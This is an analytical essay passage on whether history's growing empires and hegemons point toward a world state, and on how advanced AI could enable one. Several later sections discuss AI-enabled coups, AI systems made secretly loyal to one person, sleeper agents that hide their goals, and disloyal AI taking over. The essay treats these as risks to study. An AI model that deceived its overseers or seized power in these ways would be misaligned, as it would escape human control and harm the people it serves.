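Leading powers could rise and fall while each new one was stronger than the last, which is how Christopher Chase-Dunn combines the cycle with the long-term trend. Chase-Dunn and Inoue write that the Dutch, British and American hegemons were each larger relative to the whole system than the one before.

*The Trajectory of the United States in the World-System* (Chase-Dunn, Giem and colleagues, 2002) provides figures based on Maddison's estimates. It does not give the Dutch share of world output, but one can estimate it. In 1700 the Dutch had about 2 million of the world's 600 million people, and their output per person was 3.4 times the world average, so their share was about 1 percent.

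| Hegemon | Peak share of world output | Peak output per person (world average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | about 1% (1700) | 3.4 (1700) |
| Britain | 9% (1899) | 3.9 (1871) |
| United States | 35% (1944) | 6.1 (1944) |

Both columns rise, which is consistent with Chase-Dunn's claim. However, the American peak is exaggerated because the war had wrecked most other large economies by 1944. The American share was only 21 or 22 percent in 1998. The British figure leaves out the colonies. Britain and its colonies together produced a little under a fifth of world output in 1913, almost as large a share as the United States had in the 1990s.

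The trend toward larger leading powers reverses after Britain if size is measured by territory, since the United States covers little more than a quarter as much land as the British Empire did at its height. Economic output is a better measure of a hegemon that rules few foreign lands, but it can also mislead. Qing China had the largest economy in 1820 but did not lead the world.

Leading powers can therefore rise and fall in cycles while successive hegemons grow larger, but three hegemons are too few to establish that trend. A larger hegemon also does not necessarily bring a world state closer. The number of states more than tripled under American leadership, partly because the United States worked through allies and military bases instead of colonies.

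Chase-Dunn and Inoue thought the growth of hegemons had "hit a wall", because no existing state was large enough to replace the United States. They expected any further unification to come through international organisations, and proposed measuring it by the budgets of bodies such as the United Nations relative to the world economy. By that measure, unification has barely begun, since the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets for 2025 came to about 0.01 percent of world output.

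### Is American leadership ending?

World-systems theorists have been announcing the decline of the United States since the 1970s. Their timing has been poor, because in Chase-Dunn and colleagues' figures the American share of world output stopped falling in 1982 and stayed level until 1998. In 2001 Joachim Rennstich argued that strength in information technology and biotechnology might let the United States lead for a second cycle, as Modelski thought Britain had.

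The case for American decline is stronger now. In *U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) show that the American shares of world output and military spending have fallen since 1960, while China's have risen. China is closer to catching up in output than in military spending. They also cite a forecast by the Pardee Center at the University of Denver that China will overtake the United States in 2040 on an index combining military, economic, technological and diplomatic measures.

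Chase-Dunn and Zhai argue that the United States is speeding up its own decline by threatening its trading partners with tariffs. Britain could tax its colonies and conscript soldiers there when it was short of money or men. The United States depends more on the consent of its allies, so it has more to lose by alienating them. This is plausible, but in 2025 the tariffs were too recent for anyone to measure their effect on American power.

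The 2040 date is also uncertain because it assumes that the United States will keep declining at about the rate it has since 1990 and that China will keep growing, though more slowly than before. China's growth has already slowed a great deal since 2007, and its property market has collapsed.

In the *Fortune* article *Ray Dalio sees a pattern that shows China killing America's economy*, Lichtenberg (2026) reads a Bank of America Institute chart of output shares over 2,000 years as evidence that American primacy was an accident of history and is now ending. But before 1800 the countries with the most people had the largest economies, because output per person differed much less than it does today. China's long period at the top of the chart therefore mainly reflects its population and is weak evidence that it will lead the world again.

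If the Pardee forecast is right, China would take the lead with a smaller share of world power than the United States has today, because the American share would still be falling when China overtook it. Unless China's share then kept growing, China would be the first hegemon in Chase-Dunn's sequence to be smaller than the one it replaced.

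## Does the historical trend point to an AI singleton?

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he considers it more likely true than not. He cites the long growth of political units as evidence. He also describes another route to a singleton, in which one group gains a sudden lead in artificial intelligence (AI). The historical trend may have no bearing on whether a singleton forms this way.

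### Bostrom's argument from the trend

Bostrom's argument is only a few sentences long. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The highest level of social organisation has risen from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies.
2. This rise will continue.
3. A singleton is the highest level it can reach.
4. Therefore intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

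The first premise mixes two kinds of organisation. A chiefdom or a nation state can use force against the groups within it, but the multinational companies, regional alliances and international institutions at the end of Bostrom's list mostly cannot. The largest states have shrunk since the 1920s, so the trend has not continued for control. Cooperation has kept growing, but more cooperation does not necessarily produce an agency that can defeat every threat to its supremacy.

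The second premise has no time limit, so a few centuries of fragmentation would not refute it. But a long delay is still a problem, because a government of Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Taagepera capped his curve at the Earth's dry land area only because he assumed that people would not settle in space. If they settled there before the Earth united, the number of polities could start rising again.

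Bostrom has other reasons for his estimate. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could help a singleton form, although wider use of cryptography could hinder a centralised one. Support for a singleton might also grow if arms races and similar problems became more serious, especially after a catastrophe. He does not say how much weight he gives each reason, so it is unclear how much his estimate depends on the trend.

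### The route through a sudden lead

In Bostrom's second route, one group makes a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and uses its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up. A group with that much power could take over the world whether it had two hundred states or two thousand.

The growth of states is not evidence that someone could take over the world by gaining a decisive lead in AI, because we have no reason to think that growth would have been less likely if such a lead were impossible. Persia's horse relays and Rome's cheap shipping would have worked just as well either way. For the same reason, the break-up of empires since 1945 is not evidence against a sudden takeover.

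The trend may still affect who could take over. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers which kind of project could become a de facto world government by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work. It ranks a private company as the least likely, because the company's government starts with far more military power and can monitor it. Larger states are better able to supervise or seize a leading project. But whether any project could gain a decisive lead depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how concentrated it is. Forethought says nobody yet knows the answers to these questions.

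### Assadi's reasons for doubt

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi finds a similar trend in the history of life. Single cells came first, then simple animals such as sponges, then animals with specialised organs, and finally groups such as ant colonies and wolf packs. He accepts that one might extrapolate from these trends to a world government, but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has ever included all life.

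Biology is weak evidence for unification because complex organisms did not replace simple ones, and bacteria still vastly outnumber animals. The highest level of organisation can therefore keep rising without the number of separate units falling to one.

The absence of a world state so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. Assadi acknowledges that for most of history the technology for an effective world government did not exist. Nobody could have governed every continent from one capital before steamships and the telegraph, so only about the last 150 years are a fair test.

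Assadi also doubts whether a world government would last. If the Earth can support life for another billion years, even a government that survived for a million years would cover only 0.1% of that time. Bostrom had suggested in 2005 that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent. His claim is about future technology, and the record of past empires does not support it.

### Hanson on gradual integration

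The economist Robin Hanson thinks the world is already integrating slowly, through officials rather than armies. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), he points out that most countries regulate human cloning, aircraft and radio frequencies in much the same way, although one might expect rival states to try different rules. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities in much of the world changed course together and adopted lockdowns and masks.

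Hanson's explanation is that elites in different countries talk to one another and reach a consensus, and that regulators follow it because they would take more of the blame for a failure if they had acted alone. He compares this to a band of foragers who settle a problem by gossiping until they agree.

*The Coming World Ruling Class* (2021) describes a sequence in which many competing groups first align into two camps, and one coalition eventually wins. Hanson sees this pattern in how separate nations competed, then formed two sides in the world wars and the Cold War, after which a single coalition became dominant. He thinks a world ruling class may take centuries to form.

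Countries can have similar regulations without having a common government. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in 2020, and no other country could force it to impose one. Assadi makes the same point about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can withhold help with civilian nuclear power but cannot use force against a state that defies it. Hanson's last stage also looks less secure than it did in 2021, now that Russia has invaded Ukraine and the United States has fallen out with many of its allies.

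Hanson does not expect a world government to work well. In *World Government*, he predicts that the first attempt will promise too much and inspire little loyalty, because it will have no outside enemy. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he asks whether a world government would decay, as old software and empires do, or keep improving, as competitive industries do. He cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Ciliberti, however, found no such effect of age.

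### Hanson on sudden takeover

Hanson is more sceptical about a sudden takeover, which he and others call "foom". *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) describes how it would have to happen. A small team would find a major improvement in the design of its AI, and the improved system would help the team find more. The system would become better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as inventing things or stealing resources, and use that advantage to take over. The whole process would take between hours and months.

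Hanson stresses that even with very intelligent machines or very fast economic growth, this requires one small team to improve far faster than everyone else put together, including other AI teams. He thinks this is unlikely because intelligence consists of many separate skills, and a single discovery would probably not improve them all. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he adds that the AI system would have to manage its own "now-enormous internal coordination problems".

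Hanson compares AI systems to firms, cities and nations. Most of these are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. Small organisations survive alongside large ones. But these checks work only if the rest of the world is strong enough to enforce them. Hanson accepts that they might fail if one AI became stronger than everyone else, so the comparison does not rule this out.

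### How large a jump would world rule require?

Fitted trends put a world state many centuries away, whereas a sudden takeover would take months at most. Reducing the effective number of polities by area from 24 to 1 in six months would require halving it about every 40 days. The long-term trend takes about 365 years for each halving, and even the Mongols took about 20 years per halving.

However, the largest state has sometimes grown very quickly. In Taagepera's figures, it covered 2.3 Mm² in 1200 and 18 Mm² in 1250, almost eight times as much. The table compares three large rises with the rise needed for a single state to cover all 133 Mm² of dry land. This rough comparison is calculated from Taagepera's areas, but he does not make it.

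| Peak | Growth since the last low point | Growth over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Persia, 500 BCE | 8.5 times (from 0.65 Mm², leaving out the doubtful Median empire) | 3.9 times (Assyria) |
| Mongol Empire, 1300 | 10 times (from 2.3 Mm² in 1200) | 2.2 times (Caliphate) |
| British Empire, 1920 | 9 times (from 4 Mm² in 1400) | 1.5 times (Mongol Empire) |
| All dry land | 7.8 times (from Russia's 17.1 Mm² today) | 3.7 times (British Empire) |

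The rise needed for a world state is therefore no larger than past rises. If a new empire exceeded the British record by the same factor as Persia exceeded Assyria's, it would cover about 139 Mm², slightly more than all dry land.

This impossible result shows that simple multiplication does not work near the ceiling. A better measure is the ratio of the land an empire holds to the land outside it. Persia's ratio was about four times Assyria's. Multiplying the British ratio by the same factor gives an empire with 60 percent of dry land. A rise like the Mongols', starting from present-day Russia, gives about 65 percent. Either empire would be more than twice as large as any in history, but neither would be a world state.

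Even these figures are weak evidence about the future. Taagepera identified only three jumps to a new range of sizes in five thousand years, and was unsure about the last. If such jumps happened at random at that rate, the chance of one in any given century would be about 6 percent, and it might not be large enough to produce a world state. The Mongol expansion also did not last, and by 1400 the largest empire covered only 4 Mm².

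There is also almost no unclaimed land left for an empire to take. Measuring empires by their share of the world's population avoids this problem, but China's share in 1800, 37 percent, was hardly higher than in 200 CE. A world state would need 100 percent, 2.7 times China's share in 1800.

Assadi writes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world economic output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country that already has 15 percent to about 95 percent.

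His example overstates how far such growth would go. On his figures, Britain's output grew by a factor about 17 times as large as the rest of the world's. A country that started with 15 percent of world output and outgrew the others by the same factor would reach about 76 percent. To reach 95 percent, it would have to outgrow them by a factor of more than 100.

Assadi recognises that several countries might accelerate together, which would leave the balance of power much as it was. He also notes that a large economic lead may not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its output alone would. But if only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might not need a large economic lead.

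### Which past cases resemble an AI?

How much these comparisons matter depends on which past cases an AI would resemble. If it would resemble an empire, the record is evidence against an AI singleton, since none of the 168 empires in Ciliberti's study ruled the world. But those empires had to govern through people who could rebel, and an AI might depend much less on such people.

AI might instead resemble a new way of organising people, such as Persia's system of governors or the telegraph. Such innovations can produce larger states, but rivals usually copy them. AI would then probably produce several stronger powers rather than one, unless the first to use it could stop the others from acquiring it.

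The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only from 1945 to 1949, is a useful comparison. The United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, which shows that a large military lead does not automatically lead to world rule. It is less clear what would have happened if the lead had been larger or the United States had been willing to attack.

A new organisational technology could be a method of government rather than a machine. Hanson writes in *Beware Competent World Govt* that existing forms of government seem incapable of managing the whole world and probably would not last if they tried. He thinks futarchy, his proposal to use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals, might be competent enough. A government that used it to preserve itself could be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. No national government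 has adopted futarchy, so this is conjecture.

AI may also be too different from either for historical comparisons to help much. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that one should work out what an event would do before extrapolating a trend through it. Past economic growth would be a poor guide to the aftermath of a 100-megaton explosion unless there was reason to think economic activity would continue much as before. Past experience is more useful for a familiar kind of task, such as when similar projects have taken a year but someone expects to finish theirs in a month.

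Starting from the mechanism is the better approach for AI, but a plausible mechanism can still lead to a wrong prediction. Carneiro's principle of competitive exclusion implied that the number of states would fall, but it has risen since 1978. The mechanism for a sudden takeover depends on one project improving much faster than all the others and keeping its methods from them. The best evidence on both would come from how quickly rival AI projects catch up with the leader, not from the areas of past empires.

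## Which limits on political size advanced AI could loosen

Imitation by rivals is only one limit on how large a state can grow. Rulers have also had to cope with slow messages, disloyal governors, more information than their officials could handle, and subjects who wanted different things. AI would change some of these limits much more than others.

Advanced AI would change message speed least, because the telegraph had already removed most of the delay by the 1870s. But slow messages mattered largely because a distant governor might stop obeying before the ruler could respond. The largest territory a ruler can hold is A = π(vT)², where v is travel speed and T is the number of days' travel beyond which he loses control. If his officials never rebelled, T would have almost no upper limit, and he could hold distant land even with slow messages.

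### Officials who neither rebel nor die

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that AGI could supply such officials. They claim people could use it to build an institution that pursues the same goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The institution would need a lasting record of its goals. The people who write a constitution eventually die and can no longer explain how it applies to new cases. Founders could instead teach an AI system what they meant, store identical copies around the world, and start a fresh copy whenever a new question arose.

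AI systems that shared these goals would do the institution's work. Supervisors could test each one in simulated emergencies and inspect its internal computations. A system that learns on the job might gradually change its goals, so the institution could regularly reset it to an earlier, tested state or have several systems decide by majority vote.

Voting among AI systems can greatly reduce random errors. If each system independently has a 1 percent chance of misjudging a case, a majority of three will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. However, copies of one system may share a flaw from their training and all make the same mistake. Human governors rarely rebel all at once, so a ruler can use the loyal ones against the rebels, but he might have nothing to use against copies that failed together.

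Loyal staff would probably matter more than immortal leaders. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

They also argue that the institution could afford to have an AI system watch every person. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching 8 billion people around the clock at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times the world's annual output. But they cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion a year in twenty years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power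 or escaping into space.

The argument assumes that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, so it concerns how long a world state could last, not whether one will form. Turchin and Gavrilets expected a world state to split up because it would have no outside enemy to hold its people together, but AI officials might not need an enemy to stay united.

### Ruling without human supporters

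Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a small group might take over a single country. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse their orders. AI systems that obeyed one person could replace these people.

A head of state might openly demand AI systems loyal to him, for example by insisting that military robots follow his orders as commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with obedient AI systems, then have those systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him. An army that later bought the new systems might not detect this loyalty. Both dangers grow if only a few people have access to the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so AI would not have to replace every soldier.

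A coup changes who rules a state without making it any larger. But Forethought argues that rapid AI progress might make the leading country so dominant that whoever seized it could go on to control the rest of the world.

AI workers could also weaken resistance to foreign rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. Colonised peoples used a similar dependence to make empires too expensive to keep. A strike does a ruler little harm if machines can do the strikers' work. However, he also gains less from ruling people whose work he does not need, so conquest might be worthwhile only for land and minerals.

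### How loyal are AI systems?

All of this depends on AI officials staying loyal without human supervision, which is far from certain. Forethought cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Such deception was still basic and easy to discover in 2025, but it could become much harder to detect as AI improves.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems goals reliably. They expect a dominant institution to manage it because it could take its time, use expensive checks, and ban competing systems. A state still fighting for dominance could not do this without falling behind. The assumption that AI officials will be loyal is therefore weakest while a would-be world ruler is still trying to win.

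A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* adds that someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it with power and cannot easily use people to control it, so disloyal AI systems could easily take over themselves. Forethought also accepts that a human coup leader might rule only until AI took over. The result could still be a singleton, but with AI in charge.

### Watching and administering more people

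*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) predicts that AI will make it much cheaper to monitor and administer a population. An AI model could analyse camera footage continuously, whereas police often review it only after someone reports a crime. "Artificial bureaucrats" could do the whole job of a policy analyst, leaving a human official to approve or reject the result.

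This could make government hierarchies much flatter. In Johnson's formula, a hierarchy built from villages of 300 people, with eight units under each superior, needs nine levels to cover everyone alive today. If AI let each superior oversee 1,000 units, three levels would be enough. If each level passed on 90 percent of the information it received, 73 percent would get through three levels, compared with 39 percent through nine.

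A government does not always act on better information. Bullock and colleagues cite a fraud-detection system that correctly identified fake companies, but the tax department was slow to respond because it had no clear procedure for following up the warnings.

People can also use AI to hide from the state, for example through false identities or complicated financial arrangements. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than officials could follow. Bullock and colleagues call this contest a "legibility arms race". "Legibility" is the political scientist James Scott's term for how easily a state can observe its society.

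Bullock and colleagues worry that a government could either become despotic or lose authority to private groups that used AI to organise themselves better. Despotic surveillance would help a ruler hold a large territory, whereas powerful private groups might break up large states. They do not predict which outcome is more likely.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country could also become dominant without conquering anyone. Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, asks whether the country leading in AI could grow until it produced nearly all of the world's output. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a radical concentration of the world economy as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome.

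When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson argues that AGI could change this because a country could turn its output into more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output in turn. Larger economies would then grow faster. He uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets the speed of growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

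Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and share neither trade nor technology. If k is 0.001, the larger bloc initially grows at 6 percent a year and the smaller at 4 percent.

| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end, when growth is extremely fast. The formula gives infinite output two months after the last row, so it must break down before then. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, but he thinks an economy could eventually double in size within weeks.

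Countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson suggests that AI could raise this to about 70 percent, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, the factor of eight has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3 and give the United States 73 percent. A factor of three would give it only half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

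No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept the loss. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, the leading country would keep its share of world output and could recover quickly once growth accelerated.

Davidson finds imitation a more serious obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying American training methods and improving on them. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. The American government would have to block many of these sales, which would make the United States poorer in the short run. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks a group that had staged a coup or an alliance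 against authoritarian countries might make that effort.

Automating research could make secrets easier to keep. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no people will know the secrets and no human spies can join the project. This argument assumes that the AI systems don't leak the secrets.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could come to own more than the rest of the world combined. He supposes that it has a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. But he had estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. At that rate the company would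 have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might already have improved well beyond AGI by then.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources would be very hard to overtake. Many past empires grew by claiming nearly empty land, and space would make that possible again. Davidson does not know whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the solar system's resources.

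### How long AI leads have lasted

So far, leads in AI have been fairly short. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months on a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Rivals can sometimes learn a good deal from an announcement alone. Davidson says, for example, that OpenAI's o1 model became much easier to reproduce once the company published a graph of how its performance improved with more computing.

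If the company in Davidson's example had a four-month lead and its capital doubled every month, it would have $16 trillion when its rivals caught up. It could pass $400 trillion by then only if its capital doubled about every two weeks.

However, released models may not show how far ahead a company is. Forethought points out that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that this delay would matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. Rivals may also have unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the index shows.

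A country can also keep its lead while its companies overtake one another. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and all three are American or American-owned. How far open models lag behind the leading models is a better guide to the national lead, because Chinese companies make many of the best open models. But this lag measures only model quality, and a country with more chips and factories could do more with an equally good model.

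### People who want different things

Loyal officials and a technical lead would not make people agree on how they want to be governed. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, the best number of states is √(ga/4k), where k is the cost of running a government and ga measures how much people lose by living under one that does not suit them.

AI could lower both the cost of government and ga, which would have opposite effects on the best number of states. If it cut the cost of government to a quarter, the best number in the earlier example would rise from five to ten, because small groups could afford their own governments. If AI instead tailored schools, taxes and public services so well that ga fell to a quarter, the best number would fall to two or three. It would stay at five if both fell by the same proportion. Some decisions, such as whether to go to war, would remain hard to tailor because they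 apply to the whole country.

AI might also help people who want different things reach a compromise. Outlying regions may refuse payments to stay in a state because they doubt the payments will continue. Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to make bargains easier to negotiate and enforce. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival countries could jointly design AI systems to represent their interests and give the systems enough military power to enforce an agreement. If those systems had a monopoly on force, the result would be a world state formed without conquest. The countries would first have to trust the systems not to favour one side.

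A dictator could suppress differences instead. In the model by Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, a ruler who must satisfy fewer than half of his subjects creates a state that is too large. Cheap surveillance and obedient AI soldiers would lower the share he must satisfy, perhaps almost to zero.

### Small states and secessionists

Small states have fewer specialists and soldiers than large ones, but AI could partly make up for this. A province that wanted independence could use AI to help run its courts and collect taxes, which would make leaving easier. AI-guided weapons could also make the province harder to conquer, although a larger opponent could usually afford more of them.

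*Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that a state may have powerful AI but lack control over the computers, energy and data behind it. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), states increasingly have to choose which hegemon's data and computing infrastructure to depend on. A foreign supplier could cut off the service during a dispute, so a small state might remain formally sovereign but be unable to defy its supplier. Taagepera's area figures would not show this dependence. Open models reduce the risk because a state can run them on its own computers, but it still has to get the chips.

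Smaller countries may also have some power over the country leading in AI. Forethought suggests that other countries could demand access to the leading AI by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make chips. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would need time to replace those machines.

The commenter who expected fewer leaks also thinks that even a small nation with a large enough head start in AI could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Small countries are the least able to prevent an attack or a trade cutoff.
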